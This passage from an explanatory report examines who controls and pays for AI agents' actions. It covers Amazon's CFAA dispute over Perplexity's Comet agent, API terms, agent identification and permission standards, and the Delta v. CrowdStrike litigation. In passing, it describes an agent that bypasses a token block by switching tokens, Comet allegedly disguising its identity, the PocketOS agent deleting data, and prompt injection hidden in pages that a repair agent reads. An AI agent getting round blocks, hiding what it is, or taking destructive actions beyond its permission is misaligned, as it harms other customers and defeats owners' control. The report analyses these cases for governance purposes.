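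The court worried that Amazon's theory would turn users into criminals, but under the court's own theory, users are the ones who access Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them. Schwarz points to a case in Delaware between the airline Ryanair and the travel company Booking, in which the judge held that a company can be liable under the CFAA for directing someone else's unauthorised access. A jury found against Booking in July 2024, but the judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss, and the two later settled. An operator that directs an agent seems to be in a similar position to Booking. Amazon has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but a payment company might be more willing to sue a business whose agent had caused an outage.

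The lawsuit continues in the district court. The appeals court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence available at the start, and Amazon can look for more. It could start with how the Assistant handles a request like "order paper towels".

Amazon can also try other kinds of claim. The judges said in a footnote that the ruling did not stop Amazon from controlling access through the terms it sets for its users. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, for example, hiQ won the CFAA argument on appeal, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

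### What the agreements require

Terms of service bind the people who accept them. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", as Schwarz quotes them. Perplexity is not obviously one of those users, but its customers are. Schwarz reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts and then changed its mind. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any of their accounts.

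A repair agent is more likely to encounter the terms of a company like AWS, GitHub or Stripe. Comparing their 2025 agreements and technical rules with Amazon's conditions for shoppers shows how differently companies treat automation. Companies revise these documents often, so an operator needs to check the current text before relying on a clause.

**Automated access.** Amazon built its store for people and sets special conditions for agents. The other three companies expect programs, including agents, to use their APIs. GitHub lets a person set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but a program may not register one itself.

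**Identification.** Amazon requires agents to identify themselves as agents. GitHub requires every API request to name the user or application that sent it, and requires a person to accept responsibility for each machine account. Neither GitHub rule distinguishes an AI agent from an ordinary script. GitHub's engineers can use this information to find whom to contact, which is more useful in an emergency than knowing whether the caller is an AI, but they can't tell from it that the caller may change its approach when blocked. A program can also put a false name in a request, as Amazon says Comet did.

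**Request limits.** Stripe's agreement forbids customers from exceeding the limits in its documentation or working around technical restrictions. GitHub also publishes limits and forbids customers from sharing tokens to get past them. Both companies have much vaguer rules as well. GitHub may act against use it judges "excessive", and Stripe forbids anything that interferes with the normal operation of its services or affects other customers' use of them.

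**Responsibility for the account.** Amazon, AWS and GitHub all hold customers responsible for what happens under their accounts. AWS goes furthest and includes activity the customer never authorised, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Under a clause like this, a shop could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do what it did. How much the shop would owe depends largely on the contract's limits on liability.

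AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use is a security risk or could harm AWS's systems or other customers. GitHub can suspend API access temporarily or permanently, and says it will make a reasonable attempt to send a warning email first. Amazon keeps a general right to close accounts.

AWS's clause protects downstream parties most, because it explicitly mentions other customers and lets AWS act before harm happens. Stripe's rule against affecting other customers is nearly as protective. Neither clause gives those customers rights of their own, so they depend on the company to use its powers.

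### An agent that keeps restarting a connection

Suppose the shop's payment company sends it a message whenever a payment succeeds, and one night the messages stop arriving. The shop's agent deletes the connection and sets it up again, which takes four API calls. The messages still don't arrive, so the agent repeats all four calls every ten seconds.

That makes 6 restarts a minute and 360 an hour, or 1,440 API calls an hour. If the payment company allows 5,000 calls an hour, the agent is using less than a third of its allowance. But suppose that after each restart the payment company's software tries to resend every failed message, and that 500 are waiting. The restarts then create 360 × 500 = 180,000 failed deliveries an hour, and other shops' messages in the same queue begin to arrive late.

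An agreement with Stripe's wording would allow the number of calls but probably forbid their effect, since the agent is affecting other customers' use of the service. Under GitHub's wording, the payment company could call the requests excessive even though they are within the published limit. The shop could fairly reply that it had stayed under the only limit it knew and could not see the queue. That is a good reason for the payment company to warn the shop before cutting it off, but a weak defence under a contract that lets the payment company decide what is excessive.

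If the payment company had copied Amazon's rule on identification, the agent would have to identify itself. This would help the engineer on duty, though it would not reduce the load. Without it, the engineer would see one customer deleting and recreating the same connection hundreds of times, and might take it for an attack or a faulty script. If the agent also gave a phone number, the engineer could ask someone at the shop to stop it.

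The payment company is more likely to block the token. Under AWS's wording, it could do so as soon as it had told the shop. The shop, which at first had only been missing messages about payments, would then be unable to take payments at all. The agent would have caused this without breaking any rule it could have checked.

Legally, the agent's response to the block matters more than the restarts did. If it finds a second token in the shop's files and carries on, it is bypassing a technical restriction, which Stripe's terms forbid. If the payment company has also told the shop to stay out, the shop may face a claim under the CFAA, because its servers are entering a system after the owner has withdrawn permission. The shop should set up the agent to stop and hand the problem to a person when a token is cancelled or a notice of suspension arrives. It also needs somebody, or at least the software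 that runs the agent, to check for the payment company's warning emails at night.

### Which clauses a machine can check

Software could enforce some of these terms before a request leaves the shop, but others depend on facts the shop does not have, or on a judgement the contract reserves for the owner.

| Clause | What software can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use the API for automated access | Whether a request goes to a documented API address | Whether an agent may use a page meant for people when the terms don't mention it |
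| Identify the agent | Whether each request carries the agreed name | Whether the name is true |
| Stay within request limits | The number of calls, across all the shop's agents | Whether a pattern below the limit is still excessive |
| Don't get round restrictions | Whether the agent has switched tokens after a refusal | Whether the second token had a legitimate purpose |
| Don't disrupt the service | Delays and errors, if the owner shares them | Whether this customer caused them, and how serious they are |
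| Answer for the account | Which token sent a request | How the shop and the agent's supplier divide the cost |
| Stop when suspended | Whether the owner has cancelled the token or sent a notice | Whether the suspension was justified |

The request limit is the easiest rule to automate. A shop should count calls from all its agents together, because their total can exceed the limit even when each agent stays within it. The rule against switching tokens is nearly as easy to automate, and more valuable. Software can block an agent from trying a second token after the first has failed. This would also block some innocent cases, such as when the first token has expired, but a person can sort those out in a few minutes.

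The rule against disrupting the service matters most to downstream parties, but the shop can't check alone whether its agent is following it. In the example, the agent needed to know that its restarts were filling a queue. Without changing its contract, the payment company could include the queue's length in its reply to each call or publish a separate limit on restarts. A limit of three an hour would have allowed a sensible attempt at repair and prevented nearly all the extra deliveries.

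An agent could also read the terms and judge whether an action is allowed. This might catch obvious violations, but the agent's reading does not bind the owner, and an agent under pressure to finish a repair may favour an interpretation that permits it. Where a clause leaves the decision to the owner, as GitHub's rule on excessive use does, the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an action is allowed. The shop would have to ask the payment company, ideally long before anything fails, which repairs its agent may attempt and how often.

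Companies are unlikely to negotiate such questions with every small customer, but they could publish one list for everyone, specifying which calls an agent may repeat, how many times, and which failures it should report and leave alone. Goldman worries about a web where people must study the terms of every service they visit to avoid being sued. A short list that software can read would reduce that problem for agents, provided the company treats customers who follow it as complying with the contract.

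## Proposals for identifying agents and limiting their permissions

A payment company that publishes rules for repair agents still needs to know which requests come from an agent, who is responsible for it and what each request will do, and a token alone reveals little of this. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and co-authors argued that better training isn't enough, because even a well-trained agent gives other companies no assurance that anyone will answer for its actions. They proposed "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents, and compared it to HTTPS, the encryption that online shopping relies on.

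Chan and co-authors gave this infrastructure three functions: linking actions to particular agents and their users, shaping how agents interact with others, and detecting and remedying harm. Their examples include IDs for agents, separate channels for agents' traffic, incident reports and ways to undo what an agent has done. By December 2026 companies had built much of the infrastructure for linking actions to agents and users, but very little that lets two companies work together to reverse an agent's mistake.

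### Signing web requests

Web Bot Auth is a method of signing web requests so that a website can check which service sent them. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it.

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their user-agent string or network address. As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, points out, any program can copy a user-agent string, and cloud companies share and reassign addresses. Investigators had to rely on clues like these to connect the agents on the German developers' wiki to OpenAI. With Web Bot Auth, the process is:

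1. The agent's operator or supplier creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. It adds the signature, a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the address of the public key.
3. The server that receives the request fetches the public key, checks the signature, and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

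The server can then count, limit or block requests from that address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF's current draft, claims only that the signature proves somebody with a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. The agent could still be harmful or lack permission to do what it asks.

For repairs, it matters a great deal which parts of a request are signed. The draft requires a signature to cover at least the name of the server receiving the request. If it covers nothing else, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on a different request to that server until the signature expires. An attacker could move the signature from a harmless request to read a queue's status to a request to delete the queue. The attacker would still need a valid token, but the payment company's records would show the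 shop's agent as the sender. The shop can prevent this by also signing the type of request, its full address and a digest of its contents, which is a short code that changes if the contents change. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages.

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute. Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because even after the operator removes the public key from its website, servers that kept a copy will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they next refresh. In the draft's example, a server may keep its copy for a day.

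Large companies already use the method. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses. The standard is late. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* scheduled a specification to reach its final reviewers by April 2026, but the working group did not adopt a draft until September.

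A signature may identify only the company that supplies an agent. If a thousand shops use the same supplier and one shop's agent misbehaves, a payment company might have to block all thousand. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a server being able to identify an intermediary but not the user behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that websites can now act against one account behind a shared agent with a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for the user. Amazon plans to let each customer of its agent service sign with a separate key, which would let websites act against a single business in a similar way.

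Signing also depends on the operator's cooperation. An operator can leave requests unsigned, or abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients. A website also cannot treat every unsigned visitor as suspicious, because most web requests carry no signature.

### Who gets to refuse an agent

A website that can identify every agent can also block the ones it doesn't want. EFF (2026) warns that websites could admit only an approved list of signed bots, shutting out competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. Researchers, archivists and small companies would suffer most. The concern is reasonable, since Amazon has tried to block Perplexity's shopping agent while running its own. Tech Policy Press raises a similar concern about Cloudflare, which alone decides which AI bots go on the block list it maintains for a significant share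 of the web.

Under the charter in *WG Action*, the IETF's working group has to address the effects on the openness of the web. One possible answer is to let agents prove they are trustworthy without giving a name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which an independent body, called an anchor, checks that a bot's operator meets published conditions, such as being a registered company, and issues a credential. The bot then proves to a website that it has a credential from that anchor, without revealing which credential it has. The website can still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't single out one company's bot or link its visits.

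Under Rescorla and Barnes's design, websites could no longer audit a particular bot or keep lists of allowed and banned bots. They accept this drawback, and warn that the design has not yet had much security analysis.

Anonymous credentials would suit an agent that reads public pages. They make little sense for repairs, because the payment company already knows the shop as a customer and needs to know whom to phone if the repair goes wrong. Websites could therefore require a name only from agents that try to change something. That would answer much of EFF's objection, although a dominant platform could still block rivals' agents from working in its customers' accounts.

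### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A signature identifies an agent but gives it no permissions. Most proposals for granting permissions build on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to their account with another service without sharing a password.

The most advanced extension is in Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. It relies on an identity provider, a service through which a company's staff sign in to many different apps. In the draft's example, a company uses a wiki and a chat service from different suppliers, and the wiki needs access to an employee's chats:

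1. The employee signs in to the wiki through the identity provider.
2. The wiki asks the identity provider for permission to use the chat service on the employee's behalf.
3. If the company's policy allows it, the identity provider signs a short statement that names the employee, the wiki and the chat service, and gives an expiry time. The statement can also list what the wiki may do.
4. The wiki sends the statement to the chat service, which applies its own rules and either issues a token or refuses.

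The employee doesn't have to approve each connection, and the company can control all of them from one place. The chat service still makes the final decision about its own system. The sample statement in the draft is valid for 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

The software company Nango reports that Anthropic's Claude and the code editor VS Code have used this method since June 2026. WorkOS, another software company, notes that the underlying draft is not yet a finished standard.

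The statement has to name the user and the app, but naming a separate agent is optional. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a token request that always identifies both the user and the agent. The draft expired in February 2026. Two months later, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) stated that existing standards still had no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across organisations.

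According to the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026), a participant had asked Claude to find every recent draft on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation alone. That was "too much for one person to read." Until the IETF settles on one format, a payment company that supports one of these drafts may have to rewrite its software for another.

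This method is also awkward for repairs, because it starts with a person who has signed in, and an agent responding to an alarm at night may not have one. OAuth also lets a program get a token on its own behalf, but the payment company can't tell from that token which human is responsible. The payment company would also have to trust the shop's identity provider, which it may be reluctant to do for a small customer.

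*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes two recommendations that organisations could follow without waiting for a new standard. Agents should use credentials that expire soon, because permanent API keys are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them. The software that runs the language model should attach the credentials to each request, so that the model never receives them.

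The second recommendation would have helped PocketOS more than the first. A model can use a token stored in a file it can read for as long as the token is valid. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a 17-minute token could have been enough. Hiding the token does not prevent every mistake, because the software will still attach it to the model's request and send it if the action is harmful but permitted by the token.

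The token therefore needs a narrow scope too. OAuth has an extension for describing permissions in detail, and Parecki and colleagues' method can use it, so a token could allow "restart queue 17 once" instead of "manage queues". But the system owner has to write software that enforces the narrower permission. If the owner's API recognises only broad permissions, as with Railway's tokens, a new token format won't narrow those permissions.

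### Why a tool's label is only a hint

An agent also needs to know what an action will do before it asks for permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way of connecting AI models to outside tools. A company runs a server that describes its tools, and the agent's software, called the client, reads the descriptions. Since March 2025 a description has been able to include four yes-or-no labels:

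| Label | What the client assumes if it is missing | What the client can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes things | Skip the confirmation if the tool only reads |
| Destructive | The change may destroy something | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent (safe to repeat) | Repeating the call is not safe | Retry after a failure if it is |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | Treat the tool's output with suspicion |

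When these labels are accurate, a client can use them to let an agent read logs freely but ask a person before the agent deletes anything. The assumptions for missing labels are sensibly cautious, but the Model Context Protocol project (2026) says in a post that many servers provide no labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the assumptions.

The labels can't stop a harmful action because they only describe a tool. A server can label a tool "read-only" and still delete files when the agent calls it. The client sees the label and the reply, but not what the server did. While the labels were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and telling clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers.

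A payment company can mislabel its own tools by mistake, even if it has little reason to lie about them. Suppose it marks "restart queue" as safe to repeat because the queue ends up running no matter how many times it is restarted. If every restart also resends hundreds of failed messages, an agent relying on the label could repeatedly restart the queue and flood the other shops. The label is also the same on a quiet night as during a holiday sale. The project has set up a group to consider, among other things, whether some labels should depend on conditions at the time of the call.

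The risk also depends on the agent's other tools. A repair agent reads error messages and support pages that other people wrote, where an attacker could hide instructions. If the agent can also read the shop's private data and send messages outside, the attacker may be able to steal that data. Labels could help a client detect when a session combines all three abilities and ask for approval more often, but they can't make a model ignore the hidden instructions.

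To reliably block an action, a control has to operate where the action takes place. If the payment company's API rejects restart requests from tokens without restart permission, the restart won't happen even if the label is wrong or missing. The MCP project also recommends enforcing guarantees with access controls, network restrictions or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software).

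### What NIST and Singapore ask for

Governments have mostly issued advice and requests for ideas. In February 2026 NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking companies and public bodies how they should identify agents and control what agents can access. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST wants to test existing commercial products in its laboratory and turn the results into a practical guide.

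The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk that one of the paper's authors gave in November. NIST's planned demonstration covers agents in enterprise settings, so its guide may help the shop manage its own agent more than it helps the payment company deal with strangers' agents.

NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The consultancy IDMWORKS says the initiative's aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent identity and security. IDMWORKS also cites earlier NIST tests in which new kinds of attack on AI agents succeeded 81% of the time. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do even when its operator is honest, because an attacker may take control of it.

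Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations deploying agents to assess the risks beforehand, limit the agents' tools and access, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily.

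Under these recommendations, PocketOS would have given its agent much less access. The recommendations offer less guidance on a repair that affects another company's systems. A shop can limit its agent's access and have a manager approve each restart, but only the payment company can assess the effect on its other customers.

### Restarting another company's queue

Suppose the shop's agent asks the payment company to restart a message queue. Companies can already do some of what is needed to make such a request safe. In this table, "deployed" means companies use the step for similar requests, "specified" means a published draft or standard describes how to do it, and "only proposed" means there is no agreed method yet.

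| Step | How it would work | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent signs its request | Deployed for some agents |
| Scope | A short-lived token allows one restart of one queue | Specified |
| Dry run | The API predicts the result without making the change | Deployed in some systems, usually with a simpler prediction |
| Affected customers | The payment company checks who else uses the queue | Only proposed as part of an outsider's request |
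| Approval | A rule or an engineer allows the restart | Deployed inside companies, only proposed between them |
| Duplicate protection | An idempotency key identifies the request | Deployed |
| Change | The payment company's software restarts the queue | Deployed |
| Undo window | The payment company keeps a copy of the messages | Deployed for some deletions, only proposed here |
| Shared log | Both companies keep a matching record | Only proposed |

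At 2:00 one morning, a shop stops receiving messages from its payment company about successful payments. The company lets customers see how many of their own messages are waiting, and the shop's agent finds that 600 are. The same queue serves 39 other shops, whose messages are still arriving normally.

The agent's software signs a request, including its contents, with a key that the shop uses only for repairs. The payment company can therefore tell the agent apart from the shop's checkout, and could block one without blocking the other. The software also gets a token that lets it restart this queue once within the next half hour.

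Next the agent requests a dry run. Kubernetes already offers dry runs that check a change without saving it, but they don't predict the effect on customers. The payment company would have to work that out from its own figures. Suppose the restart takes 30 seconds, new messages arrive at 10 a second, and the queue can deliver 50 a second. During the restart, 30 × 10 = 300 new messages join the shop's 600, making 900. The backlog then shrinks by 50 − 10 = 40 messages a second and clears in 22.5 seconds. All 40 shops should be up to date in less than a minute, but up to 200 messages may arrive twice.

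The payment company then checks its list of affected customers. Most of the 39 shops ignore duplicate messages, but two have told the company that their older software can't and might send the same order twice.

A payment company won't want to reveal who its customers are or how its systems connect them. It can instead reply that the restart affects other customers and needs approval. If the reply included an exact count of those customers, a competitor could track the company's growth by requesting a dry run every week. A range such as "10 to 99" reveals less. The shop then has to trust the payment company's assessment, but that company is accountable to the affected customers.

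Approval could easily take longer than the restart, so the payment company can approve common repairs in advance. It might allow any customer one restart an hour if the dry run predicts less than a minute's delay and no risk from duplicates. This restart doesn't qualify because of the two older shops, so the request goes to the engineer on duty.

The engineer may take 15 minutes to answer. The shop's payments are still going through and only the messages are late, so the wait does little harm. A wait would do more harm during a major outage, and the engineers would be slower to reply because they would be busy with their own repairs. But an outsider's restart is also most likely to interfere with their work then. If nobody replies, the payment company should refuse the request, and it should reserve automatic approval for repairs that it has already judged safe in an outage.

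The engineer agrees to the restart on condition that the software first pauses messages to the two older shops. The approval applies only to the queue as it was during the dry run. If a colleague has altered the queue since then, the agent has to request another dry run. The web's basic protocol, HTTP, already supports this kind of condition. The client sends the version it last saw, and the server refuses the change if the current version is different.

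The agent's software sends the restart request with an idempotency key. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the software resends the request with the same key, so the queue restarts only once. Ordinary software rather than the model should create and store this key, because one model in *RetryBench* often picked the wrong key.

The payment company's own software performs the restart, so the shop's agent never gets access to the servers. A check like STRATUS's no-regression rule also becomes more useful, because the payment company can measure errors for all 40 shops, not just the one that requested the restart.

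Nobody can undo a restart, but the payment company can copy the waiting messages beforehand and keep the copy for 48 hours, as long as Railway now delays volume deletions. It can then resend any messages that disappear. It can't take back a duplicate that has already reached a shop, so the engineer paused the two older ones first.

Finally, both companies record what happened. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) observes that existing logs often capture separate events without connecting them to what the user wanted or who gave permission. For this restart, a shared entry could contain the time, the idempotency key, the token's permissions, the predicted and actual results, and whether a rule or a person approved it. If both companies sign the entry, neither can later change it undetected.

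A detailed log could expose private data about customers and staff. Replacing personal details with hashes, which are codes calculated from the original data, protects them less than it appears to. If somebody hashes a phone number without adding a secret value, a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. Leaving customers out of the shared log entry would be safer. The payment company can keep the list of 39 shops in its own records under a reference number, and the shop can do the same with the agent's full session, which may contain its customers' names and orders. If a shop later complains that it sent an order twice, investigators can use the reference number to ask each company for the part they need.

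## Delta v. CrowdStrike and who pays when a change breaks another company

A shared log can help establish whose action caused an outage, but not who has to pay for it. Courts have had little chance to decide this for AI agents. The best-documented precedent is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent was involved, but CrowdStrike, like the operator of a repair agent, had changed computers that belonged to other organisations. Delta Air Lines is suing CrowdStrike and making most of the claims that a company could bring after an agent's bad repair.

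### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computers to look for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor from time to time. It also sends out files of detection rules, so that the sensor can recognise new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code, and explains how one of them caused the crashes:

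1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could use a new type of rule. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. In its tests, CrowdStrike filled the 21st field with a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor therefore never needed the missing value, and neither the tests nor the first rules sent to customers caused a crash.
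3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved them because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. The sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, so it read an invalid part of memory and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but computers that crashed on every startup could not easily fetch the corrected version, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

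CrowdStrike did not use a staged rollout for this kind of file. If it had sent the file to one in a thousand of the affected computers first, about 8,500 would have crashed and it could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases, pausing to collect data before each wider release, and customers can now choose when and where to accept new rules.

CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because a rule that detects a new attack is most useful before the attack spreads. But the faulty file crashed computers so soon after it arrived that even a short trial would probably have exposed the problem. A repair agent could also skip the trial, since changing a setting looks less risky than changing code. In CrowdStrike's case, a small change to the data triggered a defect that had been in the code for five months.

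### Delta's losses and its slow recovery

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports Delta's claims that it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that the disruption affected 1.3 million customers. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* puts the number of passengers affected at 1.4 million and the loss at $550 million, minus $50 million that Delta saved on fuel.

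CrowdStrike blames Delta for much of the airline's disruption. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, whereas Delta took five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta had ageing computer systems and turned down offers of help. Delta's lawyers replied at the time that CrowdStrike's offer came too late to be useful.

The comparison with other airlines is reasonable evidence that something at Delta made the outage worse. It doesn't show that Delta was careless, because airlines differ in how heavily they rely on Windows and on CrowdStrike. Delta's software for assigning crews to flights also fell far behind, and an airline with aircraft and working computers still can't fly if it doesn't know where its crews are.

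A company can't recover damages for losses it could have avoided by taking reasonable steps. Suppose Delta lost $500 million evenly over five days, and a jury decided that a competent recovery would have taken three. The jury would deduct two days' losses, or $200 million, leaving $300 million. But the deduction will hardly matter if Delta's contract with CrowdStrike caps damages at a few million dollars.

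### The contract and its cap

That contract, from June 2022, limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Consequential damages are indirect losses, such as lost sales. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability at less than $10 million. That would be under 2% of what Delta says it lost.

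Suppliers have a good argument for such caps. A supplier that had to cover every customer's losses could go bankrupt after one mistake, and would charge much more to take on the risk. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's annual revenue.

The argument against caps is that a supplier will take less care if its customers bear the losses, but a large company with a reputation to protect has other reasons to be careful. The outage has cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance, even though Delta has won nothing so far. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records $60.1 million of this in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, and another $18.1 million followed in the quarter to April 2026. But a small company that supplies repair agents might close, and a customer with a valid claim would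 then get little.

### How Delta is trying to avoid the cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging torts and breach of contract. CrowdStrike replied that Delta was trying to get around their contract, and NBC Philadelphia reports that CrowdStrike relied on Georgia's economic loss rule. Under this rule, a company that suffers purely financial harm generally can't sue for negligence and has to rely on its contract.

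In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive, writing that two "sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to exclude it. But she let Delta's tort claims for gross negligence and computer trespass continue. The rule has an exception for duties that exist independently of a contract, and the duty not to enter someone's computer without permission is a clear example.

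A Georgia statute defines **gross negligence** as the absence of even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Georgia's courts are generally unwilling to let a contract excuse it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. Ellerbe held that this allegation was enough for the claim to proceed, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". According to Delta Air Lines (2024), he said this while accepting the "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference.

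CrowdStrike's root cause report helps both sides. It supports Delta's argument that testing on a single computer would have exposed the fault, because CrowdStrike had not run the new rules in the sensor before sending them out. But it also describes automated tests, a stress test and a checker, which together look like at least slight care. The evidence for ordinary negligence seems strong, but the evidence for gross negligence is much more doubtful. Delta can't use CrowdStrike's later improvements to prove either, because US courts generally exclude such evidence so that companies are not afraid to fix their mistakes.

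To prove **computer trespass**, Delta must show that CrowdStrike knew it had no permission. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates but received the file anyway. It also alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny, according to ch-aviation. CrowdStrike can answer that Delta had declined only new versions of the sensor, and that a customer who buys protection from new attacks presumably wants new rules. The dispute may therefore depend on whether a configuration file counts as an update.

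Transportation Today reported that the judge's ruling had dismantled most of the lawsuit, while AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported that she let most of the claims proceed. AirlineGeeks is closer on the claims, because Delta had already withdrawn two and the judge narrowed the fraud claim rather than dismissing it. But the lawsuit may still be worth much less, as Transportation Today's account implies, because Carlinsky expects the contract to limit damages on the remaining claims to "single-digit millions".

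The judge was deciding only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In June 2026 CrowdStrike reported that discovery, when each side obtains the other's evidence, was still under way. More than two years after the outage, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike was negligent or whether the cap applies.

### Passengers and other people without a contract

Some of the stranded passengers also sued CrowdStrike. One of them, Julio del Rio, wanted the company to pay for new flights and Uber rides, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025), which dismissed the case in June 2025. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Chiem (2026) reports in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear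 CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that they also claimed for stress and physical injuries.

This case is a weaker precedent for other industries, because the judge's reasoning was specific to airlines. A 1978 federal law prevents states from regulating airlines' prices and services, and the judge thought that making suppliers liable to passengers would affect both. He wrote that suppliers would probably charge airlines more to cover the risk (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*). The law would not block claims over an outage at a shop or a hospital.

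It would still face the economic loss rule, which is harshest for people who have no contract to sue under. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a repair yard carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, putting the ship out of use for two weeks. The US Supreme Court held that the people who had hired the ship could not recover their lost profits from the yard, because they had no contract with it. A company that loses sales because a stranger's agent has disabled its payment provider is in much the same position.

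The rule is usually defended on the grounds that financial losses spread too far. One outage delays a flight, a passenger misses a meeting, and the passenger's employer loses a sale. Nobody could insure against claims from everyone in that chain. But some courts make exceptions when the victim is easy to foresee. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost because the builder renovated its premises late, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. A payment company's other customers are also easy to foresee, but there may be thousands of them, and California's courts have since been cautious about extending the exception to large groups.

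Passengers do have a contract with Delta. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported in January that a federal judge had let them pursue some of their claims against the airline. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta's treatment of its customers but has closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Passengers can therefore claim from Delta, and Delta from CrowdStrike, but Delta may have to cover anything above the cap itself. The car rental firms that lost bookings in the PocketOS case would likewise have to claim first from PocketOS, the company they were paying.

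### Who answers for what an agent does

Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody was quite sure of the answer. One part of the question is clearer, because courts and legislatures have generally attributed a program's actions to whoever deployed it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. But a court seems unlikely to accept the same argument from a company whose agent had caused an outage.

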